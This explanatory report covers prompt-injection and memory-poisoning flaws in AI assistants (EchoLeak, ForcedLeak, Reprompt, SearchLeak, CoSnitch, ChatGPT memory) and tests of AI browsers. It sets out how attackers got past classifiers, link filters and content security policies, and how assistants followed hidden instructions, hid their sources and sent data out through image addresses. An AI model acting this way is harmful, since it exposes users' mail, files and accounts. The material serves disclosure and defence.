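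LayerX demonstrated the result with a user who asked ChatGPT for a program. The tainted memory made ChatGPT add code that would fetch and run more code from an outside server, with a mild warning that was easy to miss. LayerX gave no success rate and withheld the technical details. The flaw affected ChatGPT in any browser, but LayerX considered Atlas users more exposed because Atlas logged them in to ChatGPT by default. Atlas also blocked only about 6% of malicious pages (6 of 103) in the company's tests, while Chrome blocked 47% and Edge 53%.

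LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI. Neither LayerX's account nor The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025) includes a reply from OpenAI or mentions a fix. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that Atlas would close on 9 August 2026 and its agent features would move to the ChatGPT desktop app. Closing Atlas removed one source of exposure, but would not by itself fix the flaw, which also worked in other browsers.

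### False facts need no command

Unlike the instruction to ChatGPT in Rehberger's demonstration, the false bank account in the opening example is only a statement. It causes damage because the assistant believes it.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested plain false statements against Aegis, a memory product developed by Karunanidhi's company. Karunanidhi took LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, and added wrong answers written as ordinary conversation. One gave the wrong number of playlists in a user's Spotify account. The false statements made up 1.2% of the memory and cut accuracy from 85% to 30%. The attacker in this test knew the questions in advance, which is most realistic for an assistant with a predictable job.

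Aegis screens each entry before saving it. The screen caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 false statements. Karunanidhi argues that no filter that examines only the text could do much better, because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. To reject a statement that gives the wrong number of playlists, the filter would need access to the correct number.

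Injected text gets past AI models more often when it is stated as fact than when it is phrased as an order. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, planted false payment accounts, contact details and standing instructions in documents that six current models read. Some documents bluntly ordered the model to ignore an earlier setting, while others simply stated the new information. Taken together, five of the models saved something from 12% of the blunt documents and 53% of the plain ones. The sixth, the open model Llama 4 Maverick, saved everything. Torres and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked a ChatGPT model to look for prompt injection in their attack emails. It caught 85% of those written as commands, but only 6% of those written as false facts or polite requests.

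A stored instruction can be more dangerous than a stored false fact in one respect, because it may apply to every later conversation, as the one in Rehberger's demonstration did. A false fact usually matters only when its subject comes up, but the model may then have no reason to reject it. In Motwani's test without defences, instructions to copy material to an outside address worked on only two of the six models. False details that filled a gap in what the user had told the assistant worked at least 44% of the time on five of them.

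### Screening entries before and after saving

Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry, which uses a model to judge each entry before the agent saves it. Its strictest version scores the entry on seven criteria, including its source, whether it contradicts other memories and whether it could redirect messages or leak information. A second model then checks for signs that the entry manipulated the first. This version reduced the share of hostile entries saved to an average of 15% on the three larger models, but Llama 3.1 8B still let through 77%. Adding a check when entries were retrieved brought the end-to-end success rate of attacks below 12% on the larger models and to an average of 20% on Llama.

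In the simulated week, AM-Sentry lowered answers' scores slightly, by up to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with reference answers. However, the attacks were not adapted to AM-Sentry, and the researchers chose its scoring weights by intuition.

Sunil and colleagues had less success with trust scores. When GPT-4o mini assigned them, the system rejected all 23 entries it considered, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, all with a perfect score, and 54 of them were poisoned. The scores measured the model's confidence, which a well-worded attack could raise. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) also found that defences applied when an entry is saved weaken sharply against attacks less direct than an openly corrupted entry.

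### Recording where a memory came from

A defence can record the source of each memory entry and limit what entries from outside may do, without judging whether they are true. The assistant has to record the source when it saves the entry. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, points out that an agent usually rewrites a web page in its own words, so without this record nothing in the note shows that the information came from a stranger.

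An assistant can use the record to rank trusted entries higher when it searches its memory. Aegis does this by adding each entry's trust score to its score for similarity to the question. At its original settings, the trust score could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false statements gained 0.32 by being phrased like the questions, so the defence had no measurable effect. A larger trust score raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a memory where most outside content was harmless. In another memory, where the correct answers had also come from outside, the same setting shut out every useful entry for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places for outside entries instead, but has not built this.

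Motwani tested stricter rules on a simulated office assistant over 60 sessions, with 150 planted items per model. In one version, the model saw a label showing which entries came from outside, but the software enforced nothing. In the other, the software stopped untrusted entries from starting an action and asked the user to confirm any untrusted detail before the assistant acted on it. The table shows the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action, then, with no attacker present, the share of legitimate requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user.

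| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, labels only | Attack success, rules enforced | Completed alone, no defence | Completed alone, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
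| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four models, but a company that relies on them needs its model to keep following them after each update. With the rules enforced, every model completed 86% of requests without involving the user. Each genuine fact from outside required one exchange with the user, either a question from the model or a confirmation request from the software. After that, the system treated the fact as the user's own statement. The simulated work included 15 such facts in 105 requests, which accounts for the other 14%, so the number of exchanges depends on how many outside facts an assistant relies on.

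Labels without enforcement often took more work because the software merged memory entries on the same topic and gave each merged entry the lowest trust level of its parts. If the employee had confirmed the supplier's real account, the software could merge her answer with an untrusted note and mark the result untrusted, so the assistant would ask her again. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries apart prevented this.

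Labelling memories with their source also made it easier to remove planted items. After each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had carried one. All the saved planted items disappeared when memories were labelled, but 67% to 93% remained without labels, depending on the model, because the assistant's notes did not record where they came from. The experiment did not measure how many legitimate memories also disappeared. The planted texts were all fixed and simple, so a determined attacker would probably achieve higher success rates against both undefended and labelled memories.

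### Confirmation, expiry and user review

The enforced rules depend on the user's judgement. The 5% of attacks that succeeded against Llama all relied on a simulated user who wrongly approved one in ten bad requests. When the user approved half of them, the attack success rate rose to 15%. The more cautious Claude and Gemini models never proposed using an untrusted detail for an action, so a careless user had no bad requests to approve.

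Motwani's software asked for confirmation when the assistant was about to act on a detail. Asking whenever it saved something would produce more requests, many about details the employee would never use, and she might stop reading them carefully. Even if she read them carefully, she could confirm a false bank account number for the supplier by checking it against the same email that had planted it. The simulated user, by contrast, always gave the right answer.

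Expiry limits how long a false entry can stay in memory. Motwani's system deleted untrusted entries after 20 sessions unless the user had confirmed them. It also deleted genuine information. For three models that had previously found every detail they needed, a detail was now missing in 1% to 4% of requests. A short limit would suit a meeting time better than a supplier's account number, which might stay correct for years.

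Users can also inspect their saved memories and delete the bad ones. Accounts of the 2024 and 2025 flaws give this as the main remedy for ChatGPT's users, and The Hacker News reported that tainted entries stay until the user deletes them in the settings. Reviewing memories requires little besides time, and an openly hostile instruction should stand out in a short list. A wrong account number or a colleague's false address would be much harder to spot, particularly if the list does not show where each entry came from. None of these studies measured how often real users notice such entries. For conversations involving an unfamiliar site, Embrace The Red points to ChatGPT's temporary chats, which do not use memory, though this also means the assistant cannot draw on the useful things it has learned.

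## How have assistants been made to leak mail, files and chats?

Security researchers have extracted private data from commercial assistants as well as from test systems. Five flaws are well documented, four in Microsoft's Copilot products and one in Agentforce, a system of AI agents from the business software company Salesforce. Microsoft and Salesforce have since fixed all five. The cases differ in how the attacker's text got into the context, what the assistant could reach, how the data left and why the safeguards failed. The table gives the basic facts, but the safeguards' failures need more explanation.

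| Flaw | Product | How the text entered | What the assistant could reach | How data left | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | Work mail, files and chats | An image, relayed by a Teams service | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| ForcedLeak | Salesforce Agentforce | A form on a company's website | Customer records | An image on an expired domain | July 2025 | By 8 September 2025 |
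| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | A link | Personal details and past chats | Web addresses that Copilot fetched | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | A link | Work mail, calendar and files | An image, relayed by Bing | Not published | By 4 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | A link, or a web page the user asked Copilot to summarise | Connected accounts, past chats and memory | Web addresses that Copilot fetched | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |

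Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products. Companies buy Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with an employee's mail, files and meetings, while Copilot Personal is the free consumer version. In all five cases the assistant used access it legitimately had, so the attacker did not need anyone's password.

### How a web address can carry data

To load a page or image, a browser sends the address to a server, and whoever runs the server can record every address it receives. An attacker can therefore steal text by getting an assistant to write it into an address on the attacker's server. As soon as any program requests that address, the text appears in the server's records, even if there is no page or image there.

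If the assistant shows the address as a link, the user has to click it. If it shows the address as an image, the user's browser requests it automatically while displaying the answer. Many assistants can also fetch web pages themselves, for example to summarise them, and the request may then come from the maker's servers. By June 2025, Willison had seen attacks of this general kind in a dozen products.

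A website can send the browser a content security policy, which lists the addresses from which the site's pages may load images, scripts and other content. The policy does not affect pages that the assistant fetches through its maker's servers, so those requests need separate limits.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question by searching the company data that the employee can open and adding relevant passages to the model's context. According to Aim Labs' account of EchoLeak, the search covers the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Microsoft Teams chats. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can send an employee an email, which then becomes part of the data Copilot searches.

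Aim Labs was the research group of the security company Aim Security. Its researchers spent about three months studying how Copilot worked, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. The attack they developed had four steps:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions.
2. She later asks Copilot a question about her work, and the search returns the email along with internal material.
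3. The model follows the instructions, picks out sensitive information from the context and writes it into the address of an image.
4. Her browser loads the image as it displays the answer, which sends the information to the attacker.

Aim Labs calls this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. But she did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote one long email covering several common office subjects. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, but Aim Labs gives no success rate.

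The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, such as earlier messages in the conversation, passages from mail and files, and the names of the user and her company. This was less than the user herself could open, but the attacker could use the email to request the most sensitive item without knowing what it was. Aim Labs calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", meaning that an outsider's instructions make a model use internal data without the user's consent. Copilot acted as a confused deputy, using its access to the company's files on behalf of a sender who had no right to them.

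### Why three safeguards failed to stop EchoLeak

Microsoft's first safeguard against such attacks was a classifier, a separate model that screened incoming text for prompt injection before Copilot's main model read it. The researchers worded the instructions in their email as if they were for the employee, and did not mention AI. People often send each other instructions at work, so the email looked ordinary. The classifier let it through, and Copilot's main model followed the instructions. Aim Labs partly blames a shortage of realistic attacks to train such classifiers on, but also considers this kind of email inherently hard to detect.

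The second safeguard removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation with more than one way to write a link. The filter recognised only some of these, but the software that displayed the answers recognised others too, so links the filter missed still worked. The filter missed some images in the same way, and because images load automatically, the employee didn't have to click anything.

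The third safeguard was a content security policy, which stopped the browser from loading an image directly from the attacker's server. But it allowed images from many of Microsoft's own services, some of which would fetch content from another address on request. Aim Labs first found such a service in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but the attack worked only if the employee accepted an invitation from the attacker. A service in Teams had no such requirement. The browser sent the data to Teams, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server then passed it to the attacker's server.

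Copilot also normally shows which documents it used for an answer, which might have led the employee to the email. But the email included an instruction not to mention it, and Copilot followed that instruction. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

Reddy and Gujral expect that keeping outside mail separate from internal documents would have made the model harder to deceive, but would not have closed the route by which data left. A stricter list of permitted addresses would have closed that route even if the model had followed the email's instructions. They based these judgements on public documents and did not reproduce the attack or test any defence.

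### How Microsoft fixed EchoLeak

Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025. Goldman reported that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found related problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the complete fix to May, and Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and that companies can keep outside mail out of some answers.

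INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 in its database entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

Rehberger had already made ChatGPT's Mac app leak whole conversations in 2024, so Aim Labs's description of EchoLeak as the first practical attack on an application built on a language model is too broad. His attack began when a user had the assistant read a poisoned page, whereas EchoLeak needed only an email that the victim might never open. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Goldman that the underlying fault was that agents process trusted and untrusted data together. Aim Security was selling interim protection against such attacks, but his diagnosis agrees with the research on role confusion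 described earlier.

### Reprompt

Varonis reported the other three Copilot flaws. It sells data security products, including some for monitoring AI assistants, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger and the shortcomings of existing tools. Microsoft has confirmed that it fixed all three flaws, but most of the technical detail comes from Varonis.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal that began with a link to Microsoft's real Copilot website. The site accepted prompts in links so that people could share or save questions. When the user clicked the link, Copilot treated the prompt as if she had typed it.

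One click was enough because the user was already signed in. Her browser attached her session cookie to the request, so Copilot's servers accepted it without a password. They wrongly treated a request from her browser as evidence that she had written the prompt. LayerX's attack on ChatGPT's memory relied on a similar mistake.

Unlike EchoLeak's email, the prompt reached the model as the user's own message, so the instruction hierarchy offered no protection. The prompt ran before the user could read it, and the link did lead to Microsoft, so checking its address would have made it seem safe.

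Copilot had two safeguards against sending data to an outside address. It usually refused to fetch an address without a good reason, but Varonis researchers got past this with a misleading prompt. It also checked addresses for sensitive information, but only on the first request. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the address the first time but included it the second time. Varonis thinks Microsoft may have limited the check to the first request for speed.

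The researchers then had the outside server reply with further instructions, which Copilot followed. An attacker could use each answer to decide what to ask for next, so inspecting the original link or monitoring only the first prompt would not have revealed what data the attacker was after. In the demonstration, the researchers obtained the user's name, her location and details of events from her Copilot chats, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). The attack required no connectors, so it worked even on people who had never linked another account to Copilot.

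Copilot continued the task after the user closed the chat because her session was still valid, which suggests that the work was running on Microsoft's servers and not in the browser tab. A user who noticed something odd and closed the tab might reasonably have thought she had stopped the attack.

Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central (2026). Varonis says the flaw did not affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

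### SearchLeak

Five months later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) showed that a link could also start an attack in the business product, Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search. Employees use it to search their company's mail, meetings and files in ordinary language. A link could contain a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions to follow as well as words to look for. The researchers were surprised that the business product's extra protections did not prevent this.

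An employee who clicked such a link while signed in would start a search with her permissions. Copilot could then put what it found into an image's address, much as in EchoLeak. Two safeguards should have stopped the data from leaving, but one acted too late and the other allowed a destination that passed the data on.

The first safeguard converted any web code in Copilot's answer into plain text, so that the browser would display the code and not act on it. However, it did this only after the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers a piece at a time as the model produces them, and the browser requested the image as soon as that part arrived, so the data had already leaked before the conversion. A test that looked only at finished answers would have missed the leak. Varonis recommends making the answer safe at the moment the browser displays it.

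The second was the content security policy, which blocked images from unknown servers but allowed them from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches the image from whatever address it receives, so the browser contacted Bing, which then contacted the attacker's server.

SearchLeak and EchoLeak used different Microsoft services, but both relied on an approved address that would fetch content from an unapproved one. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* argues that each Copilot attack got past protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish. That may be true of the content security policy, since removing one such service from the list of approved addresses would leave the others. The argument is harder to apply to Reprompt, which affected a different product and did not use images.

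The published demonstration extracted the title of an email. This can do serious harm, because some services put security codes in their email titles. The Next Web notes that such codes often stay valid for several minutes, long enough for an attacker to use one. Varonis says the contents of emails, meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans are also at risk. That is a reasonable inference, since Copilot can access everything the employee can open, but the demonstration showed much less.

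Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-42824. According to the advisory, Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, knew of no exploitation, and required no action from customers. Varonis published its own account on 15 June but did not say when it had reported the flaw.

### CoSnitch

CoSnitch returned to Copilot Personal and combined a link with the user's connected accounts. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three separate flaws.

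The first allowed a link to run a prompt automatically. A normal Copilot link now only filled in the text box, and the user had to press Enter, which gave her a chance to read the prompt. An undocumented setting bypassed this protection. The researchers learned about the setting from a Copilot response about why prompts could not run automatically. According to the response, the setting was disabled, but it still worked when they tried it.

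The second flaw let the prompt collect data from connected services and send it out. Users could link Copilot to Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar, Outlook or OneDrive (Kantra, 2026, *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*). In Varonis's tests, Copilot retrieved whole emails, including passwords that people had sent by mail, along with calendar details, names of files in Drive and earlier chats. It then sent the data out by fetching a web address that contained it. The browser's content security policy did not block the request because Copilot made it itself, as it does whenever it summarises a web page.

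Varonis emphasises that Gmail and the authorisation system behind the connectors worked as intended. The user had given Copilot permission to read her mail when she set up the connector, so Gmail answered Copilot's requests. The failed assumption was that Copilot would use a connector only when the user wanted it to. Nothing checked whether each later request came from her.

The third flaw allowed memory poisoning of the kind Rehberger had found in ChatGPT. Hidden text on a web page could make Copilot save an instruction when the user asked for a summary. The flaw did not depend on the automatic prompt, so it could affect users who never clicked a suspicious Copilot link. Varonis showed that a saved instruction could make Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless.

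### Why closing the chat or changing the password might not help

As with Reprompt, a CoSnitch prompt ran to the end even if the user closed the tab immediately after clicking, so her data could still leak.

After a suspected attack, users usually change their password and sign out of all devices. This works when an attacker has learned the password or stolen a session cookie, but in these attacks the attacker had neither. The hostile prompt ran inside the user's own session, and any data it had sent was already on the attacker's server. If the stolen emails contained login details for other accounts, changing those passwords could still protect those accounts.

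A poisoned memory created a longer-lasting problem because Copilot stored it with the user's account and loaded it again when she signed in with her new password. Varonis found that the memory also remained after she re-enrolled her device and had no expiry date.

Microsoft says in its advisory on CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) that it has fully fixed the flaw and that users don't need to do anything. That is true of the flaw itself, but preventing new hostile entries in Copilot's memory does not remove old ones. The United Nations University says the only reliable way to clear those is to review and reset the memory by hand. Few people should need to do this if nobody used the attack before Microsoft fixed the flaw.

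Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch, but this alone is weak reassurance because Varonis also argues that the attack left almost no trace that a company's security tools would notice. Microsoft runs the servers and is in a better position to know, and its advisory also records no exploitation. The advisory credits three people with finding the flaw, one from Varonis, one from Microsoft and one with no stated employer. If they found it independently, an attacker could have found it too.

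Microsoft released the final fix for CoSnitch on 18 August 2026, about eight months after Varonis reported it in December 2025. Reprompt had taken about five months to fix.

### Company data in a personal assistant

CoSnitch affected only Copilot Personal, and UNU confirms that the business version was not vulnerable. The flaw could still matter to employers, because a personal assistant's access depends on which accounts are connected to it.

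Suppose the employee in the earlier example connects her company Gmail account to Copilot Personal, if her company's settings allow it, to find old messages from suppliers faster. The assistant on her private account can now read the company's mail. If she clicked a CoSnitch link at home, the attacker could obtain supplier contracts, passwords sent by colleagues and the dates of board meetings. Her company might not have bought Copilot, and its security staff might not know that she uses it.

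Kantra notes that, according to Microsoft's documentation, connectors give Copilot access only to what the user's account can already open. This prevents an employee from using Copilot to read her manager's mail, but it does not protect the mail she is entitled to read, which is what CoSnitch exposed.

Company data can also reach a personal assistant that has no connector to the company's systems. If the employee pastes part of a contract into Copilot Personal to get a summary, the text becomes part of her chat history. Reprompt could extract details from past chats, so it might have exposed that text.

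The official severity scores do not reflect this overlap between private and company data. Microsoft rates both SearchLeak and CoSnitch as critical, its highest category. On the industry's separate ten-point scale, it gives SearchLeak 6.5 and CoSnitch 8.8, although SearchLeak affected the product designed for company data. Both scores are based on an attack that needs some action from the user and causes a high loss of confidentiality. CoSnitch scores higher because Microsoft also counted a high risk that an attacker could alter data or disrupt the service. An employer who wants to know how much company data was exposed therefore has to look at what its employees had connected.

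### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

An address can be safe when a company approves it and become dangerous later. Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found an example in Salesforce's Agentforce. Many companies have a Salesforce form on their website that saves potential customers' details in the company's customer database. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains that an attacker could put hidden instructions in this form. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the entry, the agent followed the instructions, collected email addresses from the database and sent them out.

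The attack sent the data out in a request for an image. Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked that request, but one of the domains on its approved list had expired. Willison notes that the researchers registered the domain and then received the customer data on their own server. The policy had worked as designed. A content security policy approves a domain name, so whoever registers that name after it expires also takes over the approval.

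Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). By 8 September, Salesforce had regained the domain and begun restricting Agentforce to a list of trusted addresses, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Regaining the domain stopped the attack Noma had demonstrated. The restriction on the agent's output gives broader protection, because it applies even when the agent has followed a hostile instruction. It still depends on someone checking that the company controls every listed domain and that no service on those domains will forward a request to an outside address.

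## Which browser protections weaken when an assistant uses a logged-in session?

Suppose the employee has her company's bank open in one browser tab and a hostile page open in another. The same-origin policy keeps scripts on the hostile page from reading her balance or changing the bank's page. Wang and colleagues describe the check behind this as a comparison of labels. The browser labels each script with the origin of the page it runs on and each piece of data with the origin of the page it belongs to. When a script asks for data, the browser allows access only if:

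origin(script) = origin(data)

The same check applies when one page contains another. A hostile page could try to display the bank's page in a frame, but neither page could read the other unless the sites explicitly allowed it. Browsers have had this policy since 1995, according to the University of Washington, where Roesner and Kohlbrenner work. Roesner recalls that in the 1990s just visiting a bad website could expose a user to an attack, but people can now visit almost any site safely.

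The policy restricts what scripts can do, but not what people do. If the employee copies an account number from the bank's page into a supplier's form, Wang and colleagues do not count this as a violation, because she knowingly copied it herself. An AI assistant is software, like a script, but it reads and types in the browser much as she does.

### How an assistant carries data between sites

When the employee asks her assistant about a bank statement, the statement's text stays in the assistant's context when it opens the next page. If that page contains a hostile instruction and the model follows it, the assistant can type the bank details into a form there. The browser does not block this, because no script is involved. Both the signed-in customer's request to the bank and the form sent to the hostile site are ordinary traffic.

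*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes successful attacks of this kind on several AI browsers. The browsers automatically attached the user's cookies to requests the assistant made, so text on an outside page could make the assistant fetch personal information from a site where the user was signed in, then send it out. Trail of Bits did not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure, so users cannot tell which ones had these flaws or whether the makers have fixed them.

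Trail of Bits compares this attack to cross-site request forgery, the technique LayerX used to attack ChatGPT's memory. In request forgery, the same-origin policy normally stops the attacker's page from reading the reply. An assistant can read the reply and pass it on, so the attacker can obtain data as well as take actions.

### How Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven AI browsers

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested what a browser would still prevent if a prompt injection fooled its assistant. They tested Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet. Atlas was tested with and without Agent Mode, which let the assistant act on pages.

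The researchers built simple pages on two domains, each with different facts about an invented person called Alice. For example, one page said she liked cats, and a frame inside it said she liked horses. If the assistant mentioned horses when asked which animals Alice liked, it had read the frame. Other tests covered open tabs, hidden text, text out of view and anything the user had typed into a page, including passwords. The researchers also asked each assistant to fill in a form and to do whatever a page instructed, and checked whether chats about one site affected answers about another.

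The researchers recorded that an assistant did something if they saw it happen once. If it did not, they tried at least three more times in new chats. A "yes" is therefore more reliable than a "no". An assistant that complies in one attempt out of five has about a 51% chance of not complying in three attempts in a row (0.8³).

Roesner and Kohlbrenner used permissive settings. They let Atlas use the accounts the user was signed in to, although it also had a logged-out mode, and they let Claude carry out its plans without asking for confirmation each time. The table gives the results that matter most for data crossing between sites.

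| Browser | Read a frame from another site | Read an open tab from another site | Read a password typed into a page | Typed into a page at the user's request | Used past chats across tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | No | After switching to Agent Mode | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, when logged in | Yes, when logged in or out | Yes |
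| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes |

Every assistant saw pages as the signed-in user saw them, including her personal content. The browsers otherwise had little in common, and few of their restrictions followed the boundaries between origins. Some assistants read frames from any site. The others ignored all frames, even those from the page's own site, which the same-origin policy would have let them read. Edge's assistant was strict about frames, but it was the only one that read tabs from other sites without asking.

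Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the browser displayed as dots. According to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, Agent Mode could not use saved passwords, but that limit did not cover a password the user had just typed into a page. Claude for Chrome could also run its own scripts on any page, because it was a browser extension with permission to access every site. None of the other assistants did this.

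### Reading another site's data

The most serious result was an attack by Roesner and Kohlbrenner on Atlas in Agent Mode that let one site steal data from another. The user asked Atlas to summarise a page that contained a frame from another site. Atlas included the frame's content in its summary, then followed an instruction on the page to enter the summary in a form, which sent it to the attacker's server.

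The attack also worked in the other direction, with the frame taking content from the page around it. The University of Washington researchers consider this more worrying because the surrounding page often contains secrets. Framed pages rarely do, since many sites refuse to appear in frames and browsers may withhold cookies from those that allow it. The researchers compare the attack to an advertisement on a mail site taking information from the user's messages.

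The researchers ran both attacks on their own pages, which contained only invented facts, using a prompt injection they describe as simplified. The attacks show that Atlas would let data cross between sites once its model followed a hostile instruction, but not how often this would happen to real users. For Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the researchers established only that the assistants had the access such an attack requires. They did not find an injection that worked on those three, although developing sophisticated ones was not their aim.

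Wang and colleagues put more effort into the injections in their June 2026 benchmark. The assistant first handled private information on an imitation of a site such as a bank, mailbox or pharmacy. It then did an ordinary task on an imitation of X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms, where the researchers had planted an instruction. They counted a leak only if the exact data requested in the instruction appeared on the second site.

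Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Atlas leaked the data to the imitation Google Form in 29 of 30 runs, but to the GitHub page in only 12 of 30. This may be because the attacker controlled the whole form, whereas on GitHub an attacker can usually add only an issue or a comment. The researchers ran each pairing of sites only three times on these browsers, so the overall rates are more reliable than the result for any one pair.

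These leaks also show that keeping an assistant out of other tabs gives only limited protection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Comet did not read a tab from another site when they asked it about both tabs at once. In the later benchmark, the assistant visited the two sites in turn, and information from the first was still in its context when it reached the second.

Data can also cross between sites without an attacker. Wang and colleagues asked BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, to summarise a whole page and write the summary in a text box on it. The page contained a frame from another site, and in every run the assistant copied private data from the frame into the outer page. The assistant followed the request literally, but a user might not realise that part of the page came from another site. The researchers saw no leaks when the assistant visited two separate sites with no planted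 instruction.

### Forging actions on another site

An attacker may use the assistant to change something on another site rather than read it, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner call cross-origin action forgery. For example, a hostile page could get the assistant to fill in and submit a form on a site where the user is signed in. Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet were all capable of carrying out such an attack if an injection succeeded.

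The researchers demonstrated a harmless version with Claude for Chrome. A frame contained instructions to alter the page around it, which came from another site. Claude asked the user whether to follow them, and after she agreed, it ran a script that added a line of text to the outer page. The browser did not stop content from one origin from causing a change to another, but this was not a working attack because the user had to agree first.

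Trail of Bits tested unnamed products and found that when a user asked for a summary of a hostile page, the assistant quietly signed her in to an account the attacker controlled. She might then have entered private information there, thinking the account was her own. The attacker did not need to read any of her existing data.

### Mixing false information into chat history

False information from one site can also affect answers about another, even without a prompt injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it correctly listed seven, gathered from past conversations and several pages. If a hostile page had falsely said that Alice liked monkeys, the researchers think Comet might have added them to the list, and so might Atlas or Gemini.

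The researchers give a more harmful example in which a user visits a fake version of her bank's website that displays a false phone number. The assistant may recognise the page as fake at the time, but later give her the number when she asks how to call the bank. The researchers did not test this, so the danger is an inference from how the assistants handled past chats.

When researchers named two tabs in a chat with Atlas and then asked about them, the assistant sometimes answered with information from pages it had visited earlier. Roesner told the University of Washington that assistants probably mixed information from different origins because they were revising and compressing their memory. The browser labels the original page with its origin, but a summary in the chat history may have no label. The memory poisoning experiments described earlier found the same weakness in assistants'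 saved notes.

### What an assistant cannot do and what it declines to do

A "no" in the table can mean that the browser gives the assistant no way to do something, or that the model refused to do it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider the difference important because a hostile page may be able to change the model's behaviour but not the browser's design.

Firefox AI Mode is the clearest example of limiting an assistant's access by design. The assistant receives a page's content only when the user clicks a button to summarise the page. Firefox then writes a prompt containing the text of the outer page, without any frames, and shows it to the user. A hostile page could still mislead the model about the page's contents, but the model could not reveal a frame's text because it never received that text.

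Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini, by contrast, could all type into pages. They refused when the researchers asked them to do whatever a page instructed, and one reply cited a security rule against following instructions in web content. This protection depends on the model recognising the danger every time. The tests of different wordings showed that a model may ignore an instruction but follow a paraphrase of it. Comet ignored Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple page but leaked data in most of Wang and colleagues' runs, which used more carefully written text. The tasks and dates differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

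It is often hard to tell from the outside why an assistant leaves frames out of its answers. Without Agent Mode, Atlas sometimes included frames in its summaries during early trials but never in the main tests, which suggests that the limit came from the model. Copilot repeatedly answered that the page had no frames, so Edge was probably not sending it any frame content. Roesner and Kohlbrenner treat such answers with caution, because assistants do not always describe correctly how they work.

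### How the browser makers responded

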